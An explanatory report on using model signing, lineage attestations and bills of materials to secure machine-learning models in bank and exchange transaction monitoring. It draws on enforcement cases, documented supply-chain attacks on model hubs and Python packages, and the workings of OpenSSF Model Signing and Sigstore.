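# Model signing, lineage records and bills of materials for machine learning in financial compliance monitoring

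## What does a learned financial monitoring system consist of, and what has to be vouched for?

Model signing, lineage records and bills of materials are ways of documenting a machine-learning model so that somebody other than its maker can check which version is in use, what went into it and who approved it. The ideas come from ordinary software, where a program can change, by accident or malice, after it is written and before it runs. Such records are particularly useful to banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. The law requires these firms to monitor their customers' transactions for signs of crime, learned models now do part of that work, and a supervisor may ask years later why a given payment was not stopped.

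*Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued against Bank of America, restates the American version of the duty. A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions totaling $5,000 or more when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve criminal proceeds, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no lawful purpose the bank can identify after examining the facts. It generally has 30 calendar days from first detecting those facts. Because the rule covers cases where a firm only "has reason to suspect", the firm can break it over transactions that none of its investigators ever opened, as the broker Merrill Lynch found in 2026.

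### From transactions to investigators

Transaction monitoring searches days or months of account activity for patterns that suggest laundering, such as money that arrives and leaves almost at once. Sanctions screening compares the names and addresses of customers and payees with government lists of people and companies the firm may not deal with. Fraud detection looks for payments that the customer did not make or was tricked into making, and it often has to return a result before the money leaves. Market surveillance checks orders and trades for insider dealing and price manipulation. These tasks overlap. For example, a money mule is a person whose account receives the proceeds of a fraud and passes them on, so the same account can involve both fraud and laundering.

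Most monitoring long relied on fixed rules, such as flagging any account that pays more than a set number of new payees in a set number of days. Such rules often have false-positive rates above 95 percent, according to a review by Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*. A learned model replaces these rules or runs after them. Software first condenses the raw transactions into features, which are summary numbers such as the ratio of money in to money out over the past week. The model uses the features to compute a score, and the system raises an alert if the score crosses a threshold. A human analyst then triages the alert. In the scheme described in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), the analyst dismisses the alert, keeps the customer under watch, or escalates the alert to a full investigation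 that may end in a report.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mule detector in production at the Singapore bank OCBC. It uses gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The model takes in 280 features per customer and scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week. Analysts can investigate about 100 of these, so about 99.5 percent or more get no analyst review in this workflow. For cases that score above the alert threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a further step picks out the ten features that moved the score most, and an open-weight language model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) turns them into a short narrative for the analyst. In live use, analysts confirmed 89 percent of the alerts they reviewed as real mules, against 61 percent under the old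 rules. That result comes from one month at one bank with three analysts, so the exact gain may not hold elsewhere.

Learned models may do well in sanctions screening too. In the Federal Reserve paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested language models against fuzzy matching, the usual family of algorithms for comparing names that are spelled slightly differently. Averaged over realistic matching thresholds, the language models cut false positives by 92 percent and raised detection by 11 percent relative to the best fuzzy matcher.

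### The example bank and its parts

The rest of the discussion uses the example of an invented bank whose system partly resembles OCBC's. The bank's own data scientists built a gradient-boosted model that scores customer activity for money-laundering alerts, so the bank knows nearly everything about how that model was made. A vendor supplies the name-matching model for sanctions screening as a sealed product. The bank has never seen that model's training data and knows almost nothing about how it was made. For the summaries that analysts read, the bank downloaded an open-weight language model and wrote its own instructions for it. It has the language model's weights but not the data used to train it.

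An artifact is any file or set of files that such a system depends on. Many artifacts besides the weights, the trained numbers that people tend to think of as "the model", can change what an analyst sees, or whether they see anything.

| Artifact | At the example bank | What a change to it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers in all three models | Shift every score, or only the scores of certain customers |
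| Feature code | The program that condenses raw payments into the scoring model's inputs | Give the same weights different numbers to work on |
| Training data | Past transactions; unknown for the vendor's model | Alter what the next version treats as normal |
| Investigator labels | Analysts' past verdicts, used as the right answers in training | Turn a missed launderer into an example of innocent behaviour |
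| Calibration and threshold files | The rescaling of raw scores and the cut-off for an alert | Move customers across the line with the weights untouched |
| Watchlists | Sanctions lists and the bank's internal lists | Leave a listed name with nothing to match |
| Libraries | The gradient-boosting package and everything it relies on | Produce a different score from the same weights and inputs |
| Container image | The packaged environment in which a model runs | Replace several of the other items at once |
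| Prompt and reference texts | The language model's instructions and the policy extracts supplied with them | Leave the one important fact out of a summary |

OCBC also fits a small, easily overlooked calibration model, which adjusts the raw scores so that 0.8 corresponds more closely to an 80 percent chance of mule activity. Anyone who altered that model would change who gets investigated without changing the decision trees that produce the raw scores. The prompt matters too. When Zhang and colleagues compared three language models on 20 confirmed cases, the drafts sometimes misstated a feature's contribution by a factor of ten, and the team tightened the prompt in response. An older copy of the prompt is therefore not equivalent to the current one. A triage assistant of the kind Torres and colleagues propose would also depend on the policy documents, customer profiles and notes on past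 cases that it retrieves.

The threshold deserves the closest look because public records show the effect a single number can have. Merrill relied on software from its parent, Bank of America, that gathered related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), only groups scoring 20 or more went to an investigator. In groups that stayed below 20, alerts expired unexamined after 13 months. The missed activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars, and Merrill paid a $7.5 million penalty. In December 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already faulted Bank of America for a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for opening investigations. In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties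 against Bank of America, though that whole sum should not be attributed to one threshold.

### Why failures stay hidden

A bank hears quickly about a model that wrongly blocks payments, because customers complain. If the model wrongly gives a launderer a low score, the launderer has no reason to complain and the bank has no alert to investigate.

At Coinbase Europe, such a gap left more than 30 million transactions without proper monitoring over 12 months. They were worth over €176 billion and made up about 31 percent of the firm's transactions in that period. The Central Bank of Ireland fined the firm €21.5 million over the configuration faults responsible, as announced in *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025). Coinbase blamed three coding errors, which left five of its 21 monitoring scenarios only partly working, as Insurance Journal reported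 in *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). The company told Banking Dive that it found the errors while testing its own compliance systems and fixed them within two to three weeks. Reviewing the affected transactions took almost three years and led to 2,708 suspicious transaction reports. In a statement carried by RTÉ, Coinbase said that neither it nor the central bank could say the transactions had actually resulted in crime.

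Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has seen similar problems in market surveillance. Its May 2024 newsletter, *Market Watch 79*, lists faulty installation, bugs introduced when firms made changes, and data that never reached the system. One firm produced no insider-dealing alerts for three years because it had not switched on a news feed, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Financial Conduct Authority Discusses Gaps In Firms' Surveillance*. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the FCA saw these faults in both proprietary and third-party products, and that some lasted for years.

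Automated triage can hide suspicious activity even after an alert has been raised. In May, the OCC (2026) released a *Consent Order* against Community Federal Savings Bank of New York concerning software that closed alerts without human review. Flaws in the software's logic, data and methodology led it to close alerts that needed further review, and it closed a very high percentage of the alerts it received.

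These findings are evidence of how long a silent fault can last, though none mentions an attacker or identifies the faulty part as a learned model. There is reason to expect a fault in a learned model to last even longer, because the model is trained on past outcomes, which are incompletely recorded. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, point out that labels are noisy or incomplete, especially those that mark a transaction as innocent. Real laundering cases are also a small fraction of the total, and bank data are so confidential that most academic studies use synthetic transactions. OCBC added "negative" examples to its training set from customers nobody had labelled, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that undetected mules distort that class. Their model caught 82 percent of the mules in a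 backtest, but the backtest covered only cases that somebody had reviewed, so its detection rate across all customers is unknown. A bank in this position cannot count on its performance figures to reveal that somebody has swapped the model.

Firms can check the cases that raise no alert by investigating a sample from below the threshold, as Bank of America and Merrill did. From at least April 2020, their samples indicated that some groups scoring under the threshold of 20 would lead to reports at a high rate, sometimes higher than groups above it. The firms did not change the threshold until December 2023, and the SEC treated the samples as Merrill's "reason to suspect".

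### Digests, signatures, attestations and bills of materials

A cryptographic hash function computes a short string of fixed length, the digest, from the bytes of a file of any size. Suppose the example bank's scores run from 0 to 10 and its threshold file contains a single character, 8. SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives this file a 64-character digest that begins 2c624232. If somebody changes the 8 to a 9, so that fewer customers reach an analyst, the new digest begins 19581e27 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 digest, so anyone who noted the full digest in March can check in November whether the file is still the same. The same check works equally well on a language model of many gigabytes.

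A digest alone offers limited protection, because whoever changes the file may also be able to change the recorded digest. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Software uses the private key and the digest to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key for that exact digest. This check identifies the key but doesn't establish whether the right person used it.

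An attestation adds a statement to the signature, and has a subject, a claim and a signer. For the threshold file, the subject would be the digest beginning 2c624232, the claim might be "the validation team tested this threshold on the February data and approved it for production", and the signer would be the validation team, identified by its key. Because the format is machine-readable, the bank's deployment software can reject a threshold that lacks an attestation. The certification that a compliance officer signs for a regulator is sometimes also called an attestation, but it is a different document.

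A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components and how they relate. For the scoring model, it would list the gradient-boosting library, its version, and the other packages that library needs. An extended form, known as an AI-BOM, would also list the model itself and its datasets.

People often confuse four properties that these tools support very unevenly. Integrity means that the file has not changed since somebody took its digest. Authenticity means that a known party vouched for it. Provenance is the account of how it was made, including who chose 8 over 7 and on what data. Quality is whether it works, here whether a threshold of 8 catches launderers. Digests and signatures address integrity and authenticity. Attestations and bills of materials can document provenance, to the extent that their signers are honest and thorough. Quality needs testing, and a signature on a test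 result does not show that the test was good.

Bank of America's threshold of 20 was a bad choice, but signing it would not have exposed the problem. Every check would have passed for years, because 20 was the number the bank had chosen. By contrast, a list of required inputs could have helped somebody notice the missing news feed, if they had compared the list with what was actually connected.

The records are most useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose an examiner, or the bank's own incident team, picks out a transfer from last March that raised no alert and asks which model scored it. If the bank stored the digests of the weights, feature code and threshold next to each score, it can answer quickly. It can also identify the other transactions that the faulty version handled, which it must know before it can re-screen them. The investigators will then need to know what the model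 was made from and who approved it, which a signed attestation can show if the bank kept one. They will also need to know what else uses the same components. If the fault was in a library, the vendor's name-matching model may contain that library too, but the bank can check this from its own files only if the vendor supplied a list of the model's components.

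## How can an attacker replace or compromise a monitoring model through its suppliers?

According to the supervisors' findings, the monitoring failures at Merrill and Coinbase Europe were the firms' own faults. An attacker could try to cause a similar failure through a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target inside something the target chooses to install. The example bank's data scientists download the open-weight language model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and Python packages from PyPI, the public index for Python. A build server combines those packages with the bank's own code in a container image. An internal registry stores the finished images and models until the production servers load them. The vendor of the name-matching model presumably has a similar chain, which the bank cannot see.

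At any of these steps, an attacker could swap in a false artifact, or leave the model unchanged and run malicious code beside it. An attacker could also poison the training data so that the bank itself trains a faulty model, and this can leave every file as the bank approved it.

### Model files that run code when loaded

Pickle is a common format for saving trained models in Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python carries out as it reads the file. These instructions can call functions that start programs or open network connections. Loading a model from a pickle file can therefore run an attacker's code, even if the user only wants to inspect the model.

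ReversingLabs, a software-security firm, found two such models on Hugging Face and reported them on 20 January 2025. Each file began with code that would connect the victim's computer to a fixed internet address and let somebody there control it. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours. Neither model imitated a popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than a real campaign.

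Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had flagged neither model. ReversingLabs put this down mainly to an unusual compression format, but it also found that Picklescan could miss dangerous functions in broken files. Both models' files were broken after the malicious code. To test this, the researchers built a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk, then made a slightly damaged copy. Picklescan warned about the intact file, but for the damaged copy it reported an error and no dangerous functions. Loading the damaged copy still wrote the text, because Python ran the instructions that came before the damage.

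Hugging Face has since changed the scanner to handle broken files. But Picklescan still depended on a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, had found functions missing from the list that could run code. ReversingLabs notes that code in a pickle file is not always malicious, so a bank that rejects every file containing code will reject some harmless ones. ReversingLabs did not measure how often scanners miss malicious files or how often harmless files are rejected.

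Storing models in a safer, data-only format avoids the problem rather than trying to detect it. Safetensors stores arrays of numbers and a short description of their names and shapes, and the security blog Hive Security notes that it cannot execute code by design. It suits the example bank's language model, but the gradient-boosted trees need another data-only format, such as the JSON files the XGBoost library can write. The bank would have to ask its vendor how the name-matching model is stored.

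Safetensors does not check whether the weights are the right ones, so an altered file loads as easily as the original. The format also does not protect against other files that come with the model, or against flaws in the software that reads it. If the bank loaded a malicious pickle file on the server that scores customers, the code in the file would run with that server's permissions. It could probably read customer records, and it might be able to change scores.

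### Reused and look-alike names

Hugging Face identifies a model by the author's name and the model's name, and programs often request it by those names alone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the same names.

If the author has left without moving the model, users get an error when they request it, and they may investigate. A replacement is much harder to notice if the author first moved the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and existing programs keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and those programs begin to fetch the stranger's version. This could happen after a merger, for example, when the absorbed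 company closes its old account.

Unit 42 tried the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer ready-made models. Both still listed models whose authors were no longer on Hugging Face. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own computers, and deployed them. On Vertex AI they got into a container with limited access. On Azure they gained the permissions of the machine running the model, which could have given an attacker initial access to a customer's environment. The researchers removed the malicious code after these demonstrations. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have gone and blocks customers from deploying them.

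The example bank would face this risk whenever its deployment software fetched the language model again. An impostor model could write fluent summaries that left out transfers to certain accounts, and an analyst might not notice. To prevent this, the bank can request an exact revision of the model, identified by a code that depends on its contents. If a stranger has rebuilt the repository, that revision will not exist there and the download will fail. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy in storage the organization controls.

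An attacker can also publish malicious files under a new name that looks legitimate. In May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated a genuine OpenAI release (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script supplied with the files. On Windows computers, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

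The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The real number of victims is unknown. A bank should not treat a model's popularity as evidence that it is genuine.

The malicious code was in the script, so publishing the weights as safetensors would not have made the repository safer. The script also took its commands from an outside website, where the attacker could change them without touching the repository. The example bank could have recorded the digest of every file and found them all unchanged a week later, even though the script was now running different commands. To prevent the attack, the bank would have needed to read the script before running it, or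 run it on a machine without internet access.

### Hijacked packages

The models also depend on software, much of it from packages that other people maintain. An attacker who obtains a maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious version of a genuine package, and anyone who installs the latest version then receives it. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a popular package that lets programs use language models from many companies through a single interface.

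The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran when building its software. LiteLLM's script installed the newest Trivy each time without specifying a version or checking a digest, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. When attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, the script installed it. The attackers obtained LiteLLM's credentials for PyPI, and on 24 March they uploaded two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that collected passwords, cloud credentials and cryptographic keys. They bypassed the project's normal release process, so its public code repository had no matching releases.

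The AI company FutureSearch noticed the attack because of a bug in the malware. One of its machines had installed LiteLLM automatically, as a dependency of a code editor plug-in. The malware ran whenever Python started and also started Python itself, so it multiplied until the machine crashed, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without the bug, the attack might have lasted longer. The example bank could also receive a package as a dependency, without anyone there choosing it.

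PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 260,000 times over that period, so PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter exposure, about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI runs the index and breaks the figure down into stages. LiteLLM itself told users to check anything installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

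Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image avoided the March malware because the image specified fixed versions of its dependencies. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the digest of each approved package so the installer rejects anything else. It also suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have kept out the malware but would delay urgent security fixes unless the bank made exceptions for them.

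An attacker without a maintainer's credentials can upload a package to a public index under the same name as a private one. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, kept a component of the same name on its own server, and people installing test versions of PyTorch received the PyPI package instead. A bank could have the same problem if its private packages have names that nobody has registered on PyPI and its installer searches both PyPI and the bank's own server.

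Several other AI packages suffered attacks in 2026:

- On 30 April, attackers used a compromised publisher's account to release two malicious versions of a library for training models, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026).
- On 11 May, researchers discovered a campaign that had put malware into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones. One of the two was the package for using the French company Mistral's models, as LiteLLM (2026) told its own worried users.
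- In November, the target was Microsoft's official package for building AI agents, as reported by Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The malware sought credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub, where many companies build their software, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

Suppose the example bank used LiteLLM to connect its language model to the analysts' software. The March malware could have copied any credentials on the server running LiteLLM without altering the model. If those credentials gave access to the model registry, the attacker could have used them to replace the scoring model. More directly, malicious code running in the same process as the scoring model could lower a score after the model computed it, and the weights file would still match its digest.

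### Tampering in the build system

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks, and began signing its container images. On 21 October, this process "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM.

The attack was possible because in May the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that ran its AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed the mistake and removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories. The malicious version remained on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz put downloads at about 49,000 and saw the attacker testing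 stolen cloud credentials the same day. No organization has publicly confirmed a breach.

The March malware had bypassed the release process, so a careful user could have noticed that the release had no counterpart in the public code. In October, the malware came through the official process with a genuine signature. LiteLLM also sent it to the container registries, so users could not assume the container image was safe just because it had been in March. Locking LiteLLM to an earlier version and not upgrading that day would still have protected the bank.

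*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), analyses the malware. Like the March version, the malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. The example bank's scoring model does not need a language model, but if it shared a Python installation with the compromised LiteLLM, starting the scoring model would have started the malware too.

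An attacker could do something similar on the bank's own build server, which trains the scoring model and packages the feature code before anyone records a digest. If the attacker changes the model before then, the bank will record the altered model's digest as the genuine one, and the altered model will pass every later check against it.

A second team can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the same source code and comparing the digests. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, explain that this is harder in machine learning because training involves randomness and depends on the data and the hardware. Two legitimate training runs can produce different weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. The bank might be able to rebuild its gradient-boosted model exactly if it kept the data, the software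 versions and the starting value for the random numbers. It cannot rebuild the downloaded language model because it does not have the training data.

### Altered files in an internal registry

An attacker can change a clean model in storage after the bank approves it. Deployment software often requests whichever model carries a label such as "production". A person with permission to write to the registry could overwrite the file or move the label to an older model. Someone with permission to change only the small files around the model, such as the example bank's one-character threshold file, could also compromise the monitoring.

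*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists this kind of tampering as a threat, along with attacks on model hubs and on files in transit. It mentions one real insider case, in which an intern at the technology company ByteDance sabotaged internal models. The paper covers the case in a single line, without describing the method or the damage. The case is a reason to take insiders seriously, but a bank cannot learn from it how often such sabotage happens or what would catch it.

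Gan and Ghodsi argue that firms should ideally check a model every time they use it, since an insider can tamper with it after the first check. Each check involves computing a digest, which they found took up to 26 seconds for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. That delay matters to a service that constantly loads large models, but it doesn't justify skipping the check on a gradient-boosted model or a threshold file, which are usually far smaller.

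### How common the attacks are, and what the attackers wanted

Attackers got malicious code into widely used AI software several times in 2026, but these incidents do not show how often banks suffer such attacks. The 119,000 downloads in March could represent far fewer organizations, because download counts include automated systems and repeat installations. Unit 42 searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects that requested models under names a stranger could register. It did not say how many projects it had searched, so the share at risk is unknown. The finding also does not mean that anyone had exploited those projects.

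The malware in the package attacks and the fake privacy filter was mainly meant to steal credentials. Wiz thought the October attacker was following a known pattern in which criminals run AI services on stolen cloud accounts and leave the victims with the bill. None of the published accounts describes an attempt to make a financial monitoring model miss something. A money launderer would need to do more than those attackers did, including finding the right model or threshold file and learning which change would help without disrupting the system. An insider would already know much of this.

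Such an attack could also be much harder to notice. In March, a computer crash revealed the malware, and PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users before it blocked the package. A slightly higher threshold would not crash a computer or prompt such reports.

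## How does model signing work, and what does a valid signature prove?

A bank can use a signed list of digests to detect any change to a model's files, even one that causes no visible trouble. The main open format for such lists is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works for any type of model file and models of any size. A free program, model-signing, creates and checks the signatures.

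### From files to a signed bundle

Suppose the example bank keeps its alert-scoring model in a folder of four files. The program computes the digest of each file and writes a manifest, which is a list of the files and their digests:

| File | Contents | Start of SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| trees.json | The decision trees | 7be1a94c |
| features.py | The code that condenses payments into features | d02f5e83 |
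| calibration.json | The rescaling of raw scores | 41c8b76a |
| threshold.txt | The single character 8 | 2c624232 |

The threshold file's digest is real, and the other three are invented for the example.

The program then puts the manifest into a statement that follows in-toto, a standard layout for claims about software. It can also compute one overall digest from all the others. Other documents can then refer to the whole model by that digest, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

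Next, the program signs the statement with a private key and stores both the statement and the signature in an envelope. The envelope goes into a bundle with whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate. The bundle is a small separate file, so signing does not alter the model. The same method therefore works for the decision trees in JSON and the language model in safetensors.

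A single signature on the whole list rules out mixing signed files that do not belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that people could do this if each file were signed separately. For example, suppose the bank retrains its model and the new version gives lower scores, so the right threshold falls from 8 to 6. With separate signatures, somebody could combine the new trees with the old threshold file. Both files would have valid signatures, but together they would suppress alerts.

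### Checking the files

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains the model-signing program. According to its *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program first checks the signature on the statement and then recomputes the files' digests. If somebody has changed the threshold from 8 to 9, the manifest still contains 2c624232, but the file's digest is now 19581e27. The program rejects the whole model, even though the other three files match. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite language models and then deleted a configuration file, the check failed with the error "Signature mismatch".

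An attacker could also edit the manifest to contain 19581e27, but then the signature would no longer match the statement. The attacker could sign the new statement with a different key, and that signature would be valid. The bank must therefore tell the program whose signature to accept. Sigstore has no default signer because there is no sensible choice for one.

The bank should also be careful with the program's options. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore any file in the folder that is missing from the manifest, which is convenient if the folder contains temporary files. But with this option on, the check would pass even if somebody had added a harmful script after signing, like the extra script through which the fake privacy filter on Hugging Face did its damage.

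Version 1.0.0 of the program had a serious bug. When a check failed, the command-line tool could also print that it had passed and return the code for success. Deployment software usually reads only that code, so it could have installed an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A bank can guard against similar faults by regularly giving its deployment software a model with one altered file and confirming that the software rejects it.

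### Keys, certificates and identities

The simplest way to sign is with a bare key, a private key with no name or expiry date attached. The bank gives the matching public key to every system that checks signatures, which is manageable if there are only a few. The bank also has to keep a separate record of who owns the key.

A certificate solves this problem. It is a signed document that links a public key to a name, usually for a limited period. Many large organizations run their own certificate authority, a service that issues certificates to staff and machines. If the example bank has one, its verifiers need only the authority's own certificate to recognise any signer the authority has approved. People can also issue certificates to themselves, but Red Hat notes that many organizations' security policies discourage this.

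With bare keys or ordinary certificates, the bank must protect a private key for months or years. Sigstore's method avoids this. A person first logs in through an identity provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the person's identity to a new key and lasts only long enough to sign one model. An automated build can do the same under its own identity, without a person logging in.

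The signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, from which Sigstore should not be able to remove entries unnoticed. The bundle includes proof that the entry is in the log, so a verifier can confirm years later that the signer used the certificate before it expired, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The verifier must specify both the identity and the provider, because two people might have accounts with the same name at different providers.

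| Method | What the verifier needs | What an attacker would need | How the bank withdraws trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The signer's public key | The private key | Remove the public key from every verifier |
| Certificate from the bank's authority | The authority's certificate | The signer's private key, or control of the authority | Revoke the certificate and make sure verifiers check for revocation |
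| Sigstore certificate | The expected identity and provider, and Sigstore's public keys | The signer's login, or control of the automated build | Disable the account and reject what it signed during the attack |

For its scoring model, the bank should probably accept only signatures from its automated build or its validation team, not from any employee with a valid certificate. This would prevent a data scientist from putting a model into production alone, while still allowing them to experiment.

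An insider who can log in as the company can create a valid signature, and the log makes it possible to discover this afterwards. Sigstore suggests that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them, but this is true only if somebody monitors the log for unexpected uses of the company's identity, as Sigstore's documentation advises signers to do.

### Keeping signatures out of public view

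A public log suits a company that publishes models, because users can look up every signature made in the company's name. The example bank has no outside users for its scoring model, and strangers could learn too much from its log entries, which the bank could not delete later. The certificates would name employees or build systems, which would help someone plan a phishing attack. The dates would show how often the bank changes its monitoring, and a launderer who saw several new signatures in one week might guess that the bank had tightened its rules.

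Sigstore has supported private installations since version 1.1.0 of the program. The bank would run its own certificate authority and log, then give its verifiers a configuration file with the right addresses and public keys. It could then use short-lived certificates without publishing anything. However, the bank's own administrators would control the log and might be able to rewrite it. The bank could reduce this risk by regularly giving its external auditor a digest of the entire log, so the auditor could detect changes to older entries.

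A simpler option is to use certificates from the bank's existing certificate authority and no transparency log. Many banks already have the staff and equipment for this. They can also keep the private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without letting the key out. The program supports such devices through PKCS #11, a common standard. Without a transparency log, the bank would need a separate record of what it signed and when.

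Whichever method it uses, the bank should treat the manifest as confidential. A digest normally reveals nothing useful about a file, but the threshold file contains only one character, so its contents are easy to guess. Anyone who obtained the manifest could compute the digests of the numbers from 0 to 10, find that 8 gives 2c624232, and learn the bank's threshold. Adding a long random string to the threshold file would prevent this.

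### The cost of hashing large models

Nearly all the work of signing a large model is in computing the digests, because the program signs only a short statement and not the model. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests of Sentry, hashing took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the signature took about 9 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU).

Hashing is slow partly because standard hash functions process a file from beginning to end. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once on a GPU. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, repeating this until one digest is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. As with an ordinary hash, changing any block changes the final digest. But the two methods give different digests for the same data, so the signer and the verifier must use the same method.

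Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor. The larger figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, which the example bank uses, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the main test GPU, because modern processors already have special instructions for SHA-256. Gan and Ghodsi tested no model above 1.6 billion parameters, and Sentry works only on NVIDIA hardware. It hashes only the weights, so the bank would need to check the prompt and configuration files separately.

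Spoczynski and Melara, working at Intel, estimate that checking a much larger model, of 100 gigabytes, takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. Their estimates are not entirely consistent, because elsewhere they put the time to check 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each at 50 to 100 hours, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. The GPU estimate is at least plausible, since copying the model to the GPU would alone take about three seconds at the transfer speed they give, 32 gigabytes a second.

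The example bank probably does not need any of this, even for its language model. A 16-gigabyte model would take about 6 to 12 seconds at the speeds implied by the 10,000-model estimate, which hardly matters if the server loads it once a day.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to do this at scale. IBM signs Granite models using its own identity provider and a shared company address instead of an employee's name. IBM's *Signature verification* still describes signing as an experimental feature that might change in ways that break existing uses. The Sigstore project called version 1.0 its first stable release, but version 1.1.1, from October 2025, still had the label "Alpha".

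Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face or other public hubs. When Sigstore released version 1.0 in April 2025, it proposed that hubs check signatures on upload and display the result on the model's page. The known adopters are technology companies that publish models, so their experience may not show how well signing would work inside a bank.

If the example bank chose a Granite model, checking IBM's signature would protect it from a stranger who had taken over an old account name on Hugging Face, because the stranger could upload a different model but could not sign it as IBM. If the model's maker does not sign, the bank can sign the files itself after downloading and testing them. Its signature would protect against later changes but would not be evidence of who made the model. For the name-matching model, the bank could use its contract to require the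 vendor to sign the model.

### Adding more to the signature

CoSAI proposes that companies start with plain signatures and add more detailed claims over time. It describes three levels of maturity:

1. **Basic integrity.** The signer vouches for the model's files and nothing more. The manifest for the example bank's scoring model is at this level.
2. **Linked signatures.** Each model's signature connects to the signatures of the things it came from. If the bank further trained its language model, the new signature would refer to the original model's signature.
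3. **Structured claims and automatic rules.** Signed statements describe how the model was made and how it performed. Deployment software reads them and applies the bank's policy.

At the third level, the validation team could sign a statement that the scoring model caught 82 percent of known mules in a particular test. The deployment software could then reject any model that scored below 80 percent or was in pickle format. CoSAI also recommends signing at more than one point. For example, the data scientists could sign when training finishes, and the validation team when it approves the model. If the digests in the two statements differed, somebody must have changed the model in between.

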